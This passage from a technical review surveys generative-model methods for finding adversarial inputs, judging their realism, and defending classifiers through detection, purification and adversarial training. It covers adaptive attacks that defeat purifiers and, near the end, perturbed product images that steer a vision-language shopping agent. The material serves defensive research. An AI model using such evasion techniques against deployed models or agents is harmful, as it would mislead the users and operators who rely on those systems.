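*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) later applied related ideas to small language models, testing two approaches. One, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the rare output and then corrects for having oversampled them. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

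In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. For the rarest outputs, searches over inputs often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations. It was often the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but extrapolation could score better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. In its ideal form, splitting gives unbiased estimates for the distribution it samples from. They sampled from a fitted approximation to the real activations, so any error in the fit carries over into the estimate.

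## How far can a claim of realism be trusted?

A search or sampler that uses a generative model can only keep its results probable under the model's learned distribution $q(x)$, as distinct from the data distribution $p(x)$. The method misses real inputs where $q$ is practically zero but $p$ is not. Where $p$ is practically zero but $q$ is not, it can return inputs that would never occur.

### Errors in the learned distribution

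A missing mode is a kind of real input that a generative model never produces. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a video world model, which generates the camera footage likely to follow from the actions of a robot or a car. The method uses gradients to adjust a diffusion model's starting noise so that the video shows a chosen event, such as a collision. A driving model trained without collisions could not produce them even with this search. Its videos from the search matched the requested event less well than random samples from a version fine-tuned on collisions.

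The researchers see this as a strength of the method, because the search did not invent events that the model does not support. But cars do collide, and someone testing a planned route with the first model would have found no collisions and might have wrongly concluded that the route was safe. GANs are especially prone to this problem because they cover the data poorly, as Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) note in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*. This is another reason to be careful with failed searches such as those of Bayes-TrEx with a GAN.

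A generator can also make the opposite error and sometimes produce malformed images. To generate rare kinds of ImageNet images, Sehwag and colleagues guided a diffusion model at each denoising step towards images with unusual features for their class. Strong guidance produced malformed images, because these also have unusual features and because the model is least accurate where it has seen few examples. To keep the images realistic, they had to add a second signal from a network trained to tell generated images from real ones.

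Searching for a classifier's errors also tends to select malformed images. Suppose 1% of a generator's images are malformed, and a classifier gets half of those wrong but only one in 1,000 of the good ones. Misclassified malformed images then make up 0.5% of all images, and misclassified good images about 0.1%, so about 83% of the errors are malformed. This happens even with fair sampling, and a search for the worst errors will usually raise that percentage. A good average quality score for the generator is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the images that a study reports as errors.

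A search can also give the generator starting noise unlike any used in training. Seo and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated car whose steering command reverses at random 20% of the time. Because they wrote the car's rules, they could work out which journeys could enter a forbidden circle, which counted as a crash. When the search was free to choose any starting noise, it often produced crashes on journeys where none was possible. Adding terms that kept the noise similar to that used in training removed most of these false alarms, and the search still found most of the possible crashes.

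### Why the most probable point is not typical

Ordinary noise is not the noise with the highest density. Diffusion models draw their noise from the standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, which, like the bell curve centred on a grey image, is densest at a point that its samples never approach. The density at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, and the volume of a thin shell there grows as $r^{D-1}$, so the probability of landing at that distance is proportional to

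$$r^{D-1}\, e^{-r^2/2}$$

The derivative of the logarithm of this expression is $(D-1)/r - r$, which is zero at $r = \sqrt{D-1}$, or practically $\sqrt{D}$. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) gives a bound on how tightly samples gather there:

$$\Pr\Big(\sqrt{D(1-\epsilon)} < \|z\| < \sqrt{D(1+\epsilon)}\Big) \;\geq\; 1 - 2e^{-D\epsilon^2/8}$$

One of the driving models in *StressDream* has 921,600 noise values, so $\sqrt{D}$ is 960. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound puts more than 99.99% of noise vectors between 955 and 965 from the origin. The density at the origin is $e^{460{,}800}$ times the density at radius 960. A search that maximised the density of the noise would therefore move to the origin, even though in practice no sample will fall near it.

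As with latent codes, the right length is not enough. A vector of 1s has a length of exactly $\sqrt{D}$. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) makes the general point with fair coin flips. Every sequence of flips has the same probability, so even one that is all heads belongs to the typical set. Seo and colleagues therefore add two more checks, both of which the vector of 1s fails. Small groups of noise values must be uncorrelated, and the noise must have equal power at all spatial frequencies. But the three checks cover only three statistics of a vector with almost a million entries, so a determined search may still find strange noise that passes them all.

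Density is just as misleading for images. Nalisnick and colleagues describe how Glow, a normalising flow, assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles it was trained on. They propose flagging an image whenever $-\log q(x)$ is far above or below its average.

Li, Basri and Kluger (2025), in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*, compare several such scores on single images. They report the chance that a score ranks a random outlier as more suspicious than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With house numbers as the outliers, Glow's likelihood gets 0.24, the earlier typicality test 0.46, and a typicality test based on their own diffusion model 0.74. With images of a single flat colour, both typicality tests get 1.0, but Glow's likelihood gets 0.0 because it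 always rates them as more likely than real photographs.

A typicality test catches images that are far too simple, but it can miss an image of the wrong thing if the image has a normal amount of detail. The test can be applied to latent codes instead, but *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* suggests that this may require a far more accurate model than generating plausible images does.

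### What the most probable images look like

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability. An ordinary random sampler removes some noise at each step and adds a little fresh noise. Theirs does the same down to a chosen noise level, then continues without adding fresh noise. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce the most probable clean image for the noisy image at that level. For real images the result is only approximate, but the approximation is good in practice. On CIFAR-10, they compared its results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

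The images were blank when the fresh noise stopped early, looked like cartoons when it stopped midway, and were blurry when it stopped late. None were realistic photographs. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary samplers never return such images in practice.

In a second test, the researchers blurred 192 photographs of faces by different amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all the images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by its compressed file size. The correlation would probably be lower for ordinary photographs, since six in every seven of these images were blurred.

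In the 101-coordinate example, the equivalent of blurring is setting all 100 minor coordinates to zero. This removes an input's random detail and raises its log-density by 50 nats on average.

Sehwag and colleagues found the same preference in DenseFlow, a normalising flow with some of the best likelihood scores on ImageNet. Its average negative log-likelihood (lower means more probable) was 3.4 for real ImageNet photographs, 2.5 for renditions such as paintings, and 1.2 for sketches, even though sketches hardly ever appear in the training data. The preference also affects the ranking of more ordinary pictures. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), the most probable ImageNet samples mostly show one object against a plain background, and the least probable are full of texture.

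Even a perfect density model might give sketches a high density. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) attributes the mismatch in the Gaussian case to the number of dimensions, which a more accurate model would not change. A model that gives sketches a high density also might not generate them, because sketches may take up a tiny volume.

This matters a great deal for methods that maximise $q(x)$, including a search with a penalty of $-\lambda \log q(x)$. Removing detail lowers the penalty, so an attacker looking for a dog that a classifier calls a cat may get a smooth, blurry dog on a plain background. The classifier's mistake could be real, but it might occur only on blurry pictures. Penalising the distance between $-\log q(x)$ and its average would remove the reward for blurring, but it would not solve the other problems with typicality.

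A sampler doesn't have this bias, because it draws images with the usual amount of detail. It still inherits the model's missing modes and bad drawings. It also has to be a proper sampler. Karczewski and colleagues changed an ordinary one only by leaving out the fresh noise, and that was enough to produce cartoons. (Some standard samplers add no fresh noise either, but they compensate by following the score only half as strongly.)

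### Do people find the images realistic?

No score settles the matter, so the obvious alternative is to ask people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale for six attacks that put no norm bound on the pixel changes. Three change the colours in a photograph, and three use diffusion models. Each of 346 people rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They first had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the attention checks.

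| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

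The attack AdvPP, by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, did best. It samples from a learned density around each photograph, but its images were still on the "modified" side of the scale on average.

Fazlija and colleagues assessed realism with an equivalence test, which requires evidence that attacked images are rated about the same as real ones. An ordinary significance test would not suit a claim of realism, because it tests for a difference, and a small study can easily miss one that exists. Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of real images minus that of attacked images. An attack passes only if the data rule out both $\Delta < -0.2$ and $\Delta > 0.2$. For all six attacks, the data easily ruled out $\Delta < -0.2$ but did not rule out $\Delta > 0.2$, so none passed.

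People could tell the difference between the images. Failing this test only means that nobody has shown the images to be equivalent, but the p-values for the second part were all about 1, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant.

The researchers set the bound of 0.2 by simulation, drawing millions of random groups of 50 participants and measuring how much the average rating of real images varied between groups. This measures the noise in the averages but doesn't establish how large a difference matters. The choice of bound hardly affects the result here, because the smallest gap is more than five times as large. The ratings also depend on what else people see. Real photographs scored 1.03 alongside the garish colours of Natural Color Fool and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's subtler changes, so the gap between real and attacked images is a better guide than the rating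 of the attacked images alone.

The choice of target may have made the attacks look worse than they usually do. The classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes, and Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may need larger, more visible changes to fool it. They tested the same images on four ordinary networks and found almost no relation between an image's rating and how many of these networks it fooled. They conclude that their result does not depend on the target. However, every one of those images was made to fool the robust network, so the test cannot show how the images would have looked if the attacks had only needed to fool an ordinary one. Finding that out would require running the attacks again on an ordinary network.

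A seventh attack, designed to transfer between networks, used other networks to make its images. It had a gap of about 1.0 and also failed the test. But raters saw only the 108 images (3.6% of the total) that fooled the robust network, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

Also, the raters looked for signs of editing, which is a narrower test than realism in the sense of $p(x)$. ImageNet itself contains edited pictures. When the researchers selected the photographs that were easiest for the classifier, 553 of the 1,000 classes needed some cleaning up, for reasons that included watermarks, coloured borders and filters. A careful rater should mark a watermarked photograph as modified, even though it is an ordinary ImageNet image.

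Automatic scores matched the human ratings poorly. The Fréchet distance, which compares the features of two collections of images, ranked Natural Color Fool best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the raters' judgement. Collection size may explain part of this, since the distance tends to come out too high for small collections, and AdvPP had only 241 successful images against more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. Scores for individual images avoid that problem but matched the ratings little better. The most consistent of 15 such scores had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.46 for one attack, below 0.3 for the others, and close to zero for cAdv.

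### Has the true label changed?

A realistic change can also alter the true label, as when an on-manifold attack turned a 7 into a 9. Under Fazlija and colleagues' definition, an adversarial example must keep the label that most people would give the original image. But their raters judged only whether an image looked modified, so nobody checked whether it kept that label.

This question matters most for ACA, whose images, the researchers write, "only vaguely resemble" the originals. Four ordinary networks correctly classified about 99% of the original photographs and 85% to 91% of AdvPP's images, but only 27% to 36% of ACA's. ACA may find weaknesses that many networks share, or many of its pictures may no longer show the original object, in which case the networks are right not to give the original label.

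Researchers can check the label in several ways. Computing it, as Kindermans and Staats did for their curves, is the only exact method, but it requires a dataset with a known rule. Training a separate generator for each class, or leaving a class out, makes the label depend on the generator's accuracy. For photographs, researchers usually ask people to name what they see.

The answers can change an attack's success rate considerably. Suppose an attack changes a network's answer on 80% of images, and people still name the original class for 70% of those. The genuine error rate is then 56%. For the remaining 24%, people may agree with the network, which makes it right, or they may see nothing they can name, in which case the image has no right answer. A study can't distinguish these two outcomes if people must choose from a fixed list of classes.

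Counting only the majority answer also hides borderline cases. If 99% of people call the original image a 7 and 51% still do after the attack, the label has not changed by Fazlija and colleagues' definition, yet a classifier that answers 9 agrees with many of them. Studies should therefore report how many people chose each label.

### Evidence for a claim of realism

A convincing study would show people three groups of images in random order: real ones, ordinary outputs of the generator, and the errors that the search found. A difference in realism ratings between the first two groups would come from the generator, and a difference between the last two would come from the search. *SCOOTER* had no group of ordinary outputs, so part of the low ratings for its diffusion-based attacks could reflect flaws that the diffusion models introduce without any attack. A convincing study would also ask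 people to name what each image shows, without telling them the classifier's answer, and let them say that they can't tell. A rating study like Fazlija and colleagues' costs about £215 per attack, so cost is rarely a good reason to skip one.

People cannot tell by looking whether an image's likelihood is normal, so a claim that an image is probable under the data distribution needs a separate check. The check should flag unusually low values of $-\log q(x)$ as well as unusually high ones, or it will miss blurry images, whose values are unusually low. If a search finds no images that the classifier gets wrong, the study should show that the generator could have produced such images. One test is to hold out real images that the classifier gets wrong from the generator's training data and see whether the generator can reproduce them.

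The best evidence doesn't depend on the generator. Samples from Booth and colleagues' method suggested that a classifier mistakes thin 8s for 1s, and anyone can test that on real thin 8s. Similarly, Seo and colleagues gave less weight to training demonstrations whose actions led to failure in the steered videos, then retrained a robot's control policy. Its success rate rose from 39% to 71%. The failures in the videos were evidently close enough to real ones to be useful for retraining, though this does not prove that any particular video was realistic.

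## Can a defence detect or repair off-distribution inputs?

Defenders can use generative models too. If attacked images are improbable, a system could refuse to classify any image with an unusually low likelihood. Or it could move the image back towards the data and classify the result, which is called purification. Neither approach requires retraining the classifier or knowing which attack to expect.

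### Rejecting improbable images

The 101-coordinate example shows how well detection could work if the defender knew the data distribution exactly. The log-density of real members of class A is on average 50.5 nats lower than at the centre of the class, because each coordinate contributes half a nat. A detector that rejected inputs more than 75 nats below the centre would reject only about one in 1,000 real members, and it would always catch the smallest successful attack, which is 3,200 nats below.

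An attacker who knows about the detector has to stay below 75 nats. From the centre of the class, the attacker can then shift each minor coordinate by about 1.2 standard deviations, which lowers the logit by only 0.24. If the change must also have an $L_2$ length of at most 1, $s$ can fall by at most 1. The logit then stays above 0.7, and the label stays A.

Detectors for photographs need a much looser threshold. Suppose a detector rejected every CIFAR-10 image that needs more than 4.5 bits per pixel value under the PixelCNN of Song and colleagues. False alarms would be rare, because few ordinary test images need that many. But the average test image needs only 3.0, so an attacker could add 1.5 bits for each of its 3,072 values, or about 3,200 nats in total, without being detected. That is as much as the whole attack adds in the example. Photographs differ greatly in how much detail they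 contain, so a threshold high enough to accept the most detailed ones also allows large increases in the others.

An attacker who takes a detector with threshold $\tau$ into account solves

$$\min_x \; d\big(f(x),\, p^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\log q(x) \le \tau$$

where $q$ is the defender's density model. This is a distribution-constrained search, and the defender has supplied the constraint. The detector protects the classifier only if that search fails.

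In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could bypass ten published detectors. A later detector used an input's distances to its nearest neighbours, and its designers had tried and failed to evade it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that this detector missed adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even when the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

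### Testing queries in batches

Small differences are easier to detect across many images than in one. The test by Zhou and colleagues, which compares a batch of images with clean ones, can monitor a queue of recent queries. It measures the spread of the classifier's features $\phi(x)$ within each group as

$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[k(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two random members of the group, and $k$ is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. The test estimates how large a difference could arise by chance by repeatedly mixing the two groups and splitting them at random. If it raises an alarm only when the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones, clean queries will cause a false alarm about 5% of the time.

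Earlier tests of this kind mostly compared the average features of the two groups. One detected 91% of batches of 100 attacked images but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues' test needs fewer images and beat the earlier tests even when only a fifth of the batch was adversarial. They also report that it withstood an attack designed to evade it.

However, an alarm applies to the whole batch and does not identify the attacked images. Harmless changes in the data can also set it off, and an attacker who needs only one successful image could hide it among many ordinary queries. The test is therefore better suited to detecting a sustained attack than to blocking a single input.

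### PixelDefend and its defeat

Rejecting an image leaves the system without an answer, so Song and colleagues also tried to repair attacked images. Their method, PixelDefend, looks for the most probable image near the input $x$:

$$\max_{x^*} \; q(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

PixelDefend goes through an image's values in order and replaces each with the most probable one in its permitted range, given those it has already set. For CIFAR-10, each value could move by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. PixelDefend works this way because finding the most probable permitted image is infeasible, and a standard gradient optimiser usually made the images less probable.

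This method raises an image's likelihood, so a range that is too wide would turn every image into the model's single most probable picture. A second version therefore leaves an image alone if its likelihood is already above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using what they knew about the attacks, so this version does depend on knowing which attacks to expect.

Song and colleagues' headline result for CIFAR-10 was an increase in accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried, with changes of up to 8 levels. The 32% came from the best network with adversarial training alone, and the 70% from a network that combined a simpler form of adversarial training with the second version of PixelDefend. On an ordinary ResNet, PixelDefend raised accuracy from 0% to 46%. These attacks targeted the classifier and did not account for the purifier.

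Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system, but the gradient nearly vanished as it passed back through the long chain of pixel predictions. Ten hours of computing produced 100 images, none of which fooled PixelDefend. The team also argued that a purifier and a classifier trained separately would share few weaknesses.

Athalye and colleagues got around PixelDefend's vanishing gradient by using an approximate one. PixelDefend changes an image only slightly, so they ran the real purifier but calculated the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough over many steps. The attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy with an ordinarily trained classifier to 9%. They also combined PixelDefend with Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training and found the combination no more robust than adversarial training alone.

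The same weakness affects purifiers in general. A purifier $g$ followed by a classifier $f$ is a larger classifier, $f(g(x))$, and an attacker can search for its errors too. An attack on $f$ alone is not optimized to survive purification. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, looks for an input that the classifier still gets wrong after the repair. The defence can then no longer rely on the input being far from the data distribution, because the search has ruled out changes that the purifier would undo.

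PixelDefend was one of nine defences from a single 2018 conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning the defence made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also list warning signs, such as an attack that does not reach 100% success even when it may change the image without limit. Any classifier should fail in that case, so the attack must be flawed.

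### Projecting onto a generator's images

Defense-GAN, the defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially, searches a GAN's latent codes for the generated image closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. This removes any perturbation outside the generator's range.

But the generator's range includes images that the classifier gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues found such images very close to real MNIST digits. A perfect projection would return each of them unchanged, so in principle the defence has an accuracy of 0%. In practice, the search for the closest image was inexact and often moved these images to ones the classifier got right. A second attack, which accounted for the inexact search, succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy because its projection was poor, so a better optimiser would have made it weaker.

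### Adding noise and removing it

In 2022, diffusion models seemed to revive purification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $n$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; n$$

The defender adds noise to the image, a diffusion model removes it, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more similar as the noise increases. But too much noise destroys the object in the picture, so the defender has to choose an intermediate amount.

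The theorem does not establish how similar the distributions are at the amount of noise used in practice. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 100 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, which gives a noise level of about 0.32 on these models' −1 to 1 scale. At that level, a typical PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 still shifts the noisy image by about six standard deviations along the attack's direction. This shift is too large for the noise to hide, so if the perturbation disappears, the denoising must have removed it.

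DiffPure's first reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71% for perturbations of up to 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. On ImageNet, DiffPure beat the best adversarial training by up to 7.7 percentage points.

These results depended on how accurately the attacker could calculate gradients. A purifier runs a large network dozens of times, and storing every intermediate result for the gradient takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues estimated the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which saves memory but introduces numerical errors. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) calculated gradients directly, using a version of the purifier with fewer steps where necessary, and averaged them over several random runs. The table compares the accuracy they measured with the accuracy under the approximation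 that had defeated PixelDefend. ADP and GDMP are other diffusion-type purifiers, while DISCO uses a different kind of network.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Purifier treated as leaving the image unchanged | Gradient taken through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the older approximation, which treats the defence as if it did nothing, fails for diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, but a diffusion purifier changes it substantially, so the approximation gives a misleading gradient.

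Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with averaged gradients, leaving DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy instead of 46.8%. SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion, lowered its classifier's accuracy from 53.7% to 49.3%. DiffPure did better against smaller attacks, with 79% accuracy when the change had an $L_2$ length of at most 0.5. *ADBM* (2024) later reduced DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 from 46.8% to 45.8%.

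### Where the remaining robustness comes from

An accuracy of 46% is still far better than the near-zero accuracy of an unprotected classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* attributes the improvement to the purifier's randomness and its tendency to shrink differences between images.

To separate them, the researchers fixed the random noise so that the purifier behaved identically during the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under the approximate-gradient attack that had defeated PixelDefend fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. Averaging gradients over random runs, the usual way to handle randomness, had lowered both accuracies only to about 59%. In a separate evaluation that also controlled the randomness, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 16.8%.

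Randomness helps the defender because each draw of noise creates a slightly different purifier with different weak points. Attacks computed for two draws had a correlation of only 0.08. The averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack for the draw used in the test.

Which figure is more relevant depends on what the attacker can do. A real system would draw its noise after the image arrived, so nobody could tailor an attack to that noise, and 23.7% is too pessimistic for a single attempt. But the higher figures partly reflect how hard it is to find a good average direction, and the researchers predict that averaging over many more draws would lower them. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also gets a new draw of noise each time.

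The shrinking remains when the noise is fixed. For a change $\eta$ to an image $x_0$, the researchers define the compression rate as

$$\frac{\|g(x_0+\eta) - g(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

Purification typically shrank a change to 0.23 of its original size, so a change of 8/255 reaches the classifier as less than 2/255. The next measurement was how large a change it takes to fool the unprotected classifier on each purified image. The share of images where it takes more than the shrunken change predicts the accuracy.

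| Purifier with fixed noise, CIFAR-10 | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, noise added and then removed | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising only, no noise added first | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Deterministic denoising (DDIM) | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The first two predictions are too high, possibly because the compression measurements used random changes, but an attacker can choose changes that shrink less.

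Compression acts mainly on directions in which the data vary little. For Gaussian data, a step of size $h$ along the gradient of the log-density multiplies a deviation by $1 - h/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in that direction. In the 101-coordinate example, ten steps with $h = 0.00005$ shrink each minor coordinate about a thousandfold but bring $s$ only 0.05% closer to its mean. The smallest attack had lowered the logit from 2 to 0, and these steps raise it to about 1.6. Purification can therefore defend against off-manifold attacks. But a diffusion model shrinks changes to photographs only about fourfold, perhaps because photographs also vary in fine detail.

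This explanation differs from the original idea that purification returns an image to where it came from. Purified images lie further from the clean originals than the attacked images do. Purification did make attacked images as a group more similar to clean ones by Fréchet Inception Distance, but greater similarity did not reliably accompany greater robustness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly reports that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation and more often smooth out its effect.

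### Does more realistic reconstruction help?

Image compression can also serve as a purifier, because it discards fine detail. Some learned compression models replace the lost detail with plausible new detail, such as texture on the leaves of a tree. The output looks more realistic but is no more faithful to the original. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested in *Keep It Real* whether the added realism also makes a classifier harder to attack. Two of the models they tested, CRDR and MRIC, have adjustable realism. Another, HiFiC, produces more realistic images than Hyperprior, a related model.

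The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack at 8/255, with its accuracy on clean images in brackets. MRIC was tested only against PGD.

| Compression model | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| CRDR | 8.6% (46.0%) | 21.2% (61.7%) |
| MRIC | 12.2% (52.8%) | 21.1% (63.1%) |
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 0.02% (78.7%) | 6.7% (61.5%) |

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself provides robustness. For CRDR and MRIC, however, part of the gap comes from higher accuracy on clean images. With CRDR, the classifier kept 34% of its clean accuracy under attack at high realism and 19% at low realism, so high realism still has an advantage, but a smaller one. Hyperprior's high clean accuracy suggests that it alters images less than HiFiC does, which would also preserve more of the adversarial perturbation.

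Most of these attacks ran for only 10 steps. When PGD ran for 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy fell to 6.5% at high realism and 1.5% at low realism. The high-realism figure was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, so longer attacks might reduce it further. Adding realistic compression to 11 adversarially trained classifiers lowered their accuracy in every case.

Hyperprior shows why defences should be tested against more than one attack. Under attacks that used Hyperprior's own gradients, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 78.7%, almost the same as on clean images. Replacing those gradients with random noise made no difference, so they contained no useful information. When attacks used gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02%. For CRDR, attacks with the true gradients were among the most effective, and the loss surface was about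 equally rough at both settings. This makes it less likely that the advantage of realism comes from obfuscated gradients.

Measuring compression rates at both settings would help explain the result. If realistic reconstruction also shrinks small changes more, the advantage may have little to do with how natural the images look.

### Newer purifiers

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) purifies an ImageNet image in about one second, compared with 47 seconds for the strongest earlier method tested. It adds much more noise than DiffPure does, which risks "purification error", where the denoised image drifts into another class. To reduce this risk, a correction during denoising keeps the result within a ring-shaped region around the input. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 44.2%, a record for ImageNet at the time.

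That record may not reflect the worst case. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that several studies have found AutoAttack too weak against diffusion purifiers, although it uses AutoAttack itself, with full gradients, to make its results comparable with those for adversarial training. NADD adds extra randomness during denoising, and the NADD paper suggests that more noise helps to mislead attacks that rely on the model's estimates. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that this kind of robustness shrank when the noise was fixed.

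Most purifiers also assume that an attack adds a small pattern to the image. Blurring a picture, bending it slightly or covering part of it can change many pixels by large amounts. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, handle such changes by estimating the clean image $x$ and the settings $\varepsilon$ of the distortion together, given the attacked image $x_a$:

$$\max_{x,\,\varepsilon} \; \log p(x) + \log p(\varepsilon) + \log p(x_a \mid x, \varepsilon)$$

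The last term requires the estimated clean image to match the attacked image once the distortion is applied to it. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the method's average accuracy under blur, occlusion and distortion was 70.8%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary purification and 33.8% for standard adversarial training. The defender has to know the type of distortion in advance, though not its settings.

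### Images seen by AI agents

Some AI agents act on screenshots and photographs, so altering a single picture on a web page could change what an agent buys. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) tested diffusion purifiers on such images, using an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The agent had to pick a requested product from five on a simulated shop page and, in a separate task, answer questions about text in photographs.

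On the shop pages, the attack altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 of 255 levels, which is easy to see but leaves the product recognisable. It was designed to survive the resizing and compression that images undergo on the web. When the attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, a fast diffusion purifier kept accuracy at 85.0%. JPEG compression, added noise and reduced colour depth kept it at 40.0% at most, at settings that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. The gap was similar with a second vision-language model.

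Existing purifiers often shrink an image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model was trained on. This can make small writing unreadable, a problem that did not show up in classifier tests. In tests with text, shrinking the image reduced accuracy on clean photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at its original size reduced accuracy by about 11 points with a single pass, or 4 points with a majority vote over 20 passes.

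Lin and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the defence. On 60 shop pages, the fast purifier's accuracy was 87.5% under the strongest attack that did not account for the defence, and 57.5% under one that did. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. A version of the purifier with more noise kept 80.8% but lost 5.3 points on clean pages. The researchers treat the results for diffusion purifiers as upper limits. The attack averaged its gradients over only two draws of noise per step and, judging by the history of DiffPure, a more thorough evaluation could lower the results considerably.

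The experiments also tested SSNI, a purifier that combines detection and repair by estimating how heavily an attacker has altered each image and setting its noise level accordingly. On the shop pages, its estimate rose by only about 1% when the photo contained a smooth, visible perturbation, because such perturbations resemble ordinary image content. Using one fixed noise level for every page instead, chosen to reduce accuracy on clean pages by the same amount as SSNI, raised accuracy under attack from 56.7% to 75.0%.

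## Which kind of robustness does adversarial training give?

A defender can also change the classifier itself. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. For training images $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, it looks for the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \sum_n \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_n + \delta;\, w),\, y_n\big)$$

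PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and the weights then take an ordinary training step to reduce the loss on the results. Stutz and colleagues wrote a version for realistic changes, which perturbs an image's latent code $z_n$ and decodes the result:

$$\min_w \sum_n \; \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n + \zeta);\, w),\, y_n\big)$$

These objectives penalize different weights in the 101-coordinate classifier. An attack of $L_2$ length $\epsilon$ can lower a linear classifier's logit by $\epsilon$ times the length of the weight vector. The drop is $2.24\epsilon$ with the useless weights of 0.2 and $\epsilon$ without them, so training on such attacks pushes the useless weights towards zero. An attack that moves the code of an ideal generator by a distance $\eta$ can lower the logit by $1.0002\eta$ with the useless weights and $\eta$ without them.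 Training on these examples therefore barely changes the useless weights, so the ordinary attack still works.

### Training on realistic examples

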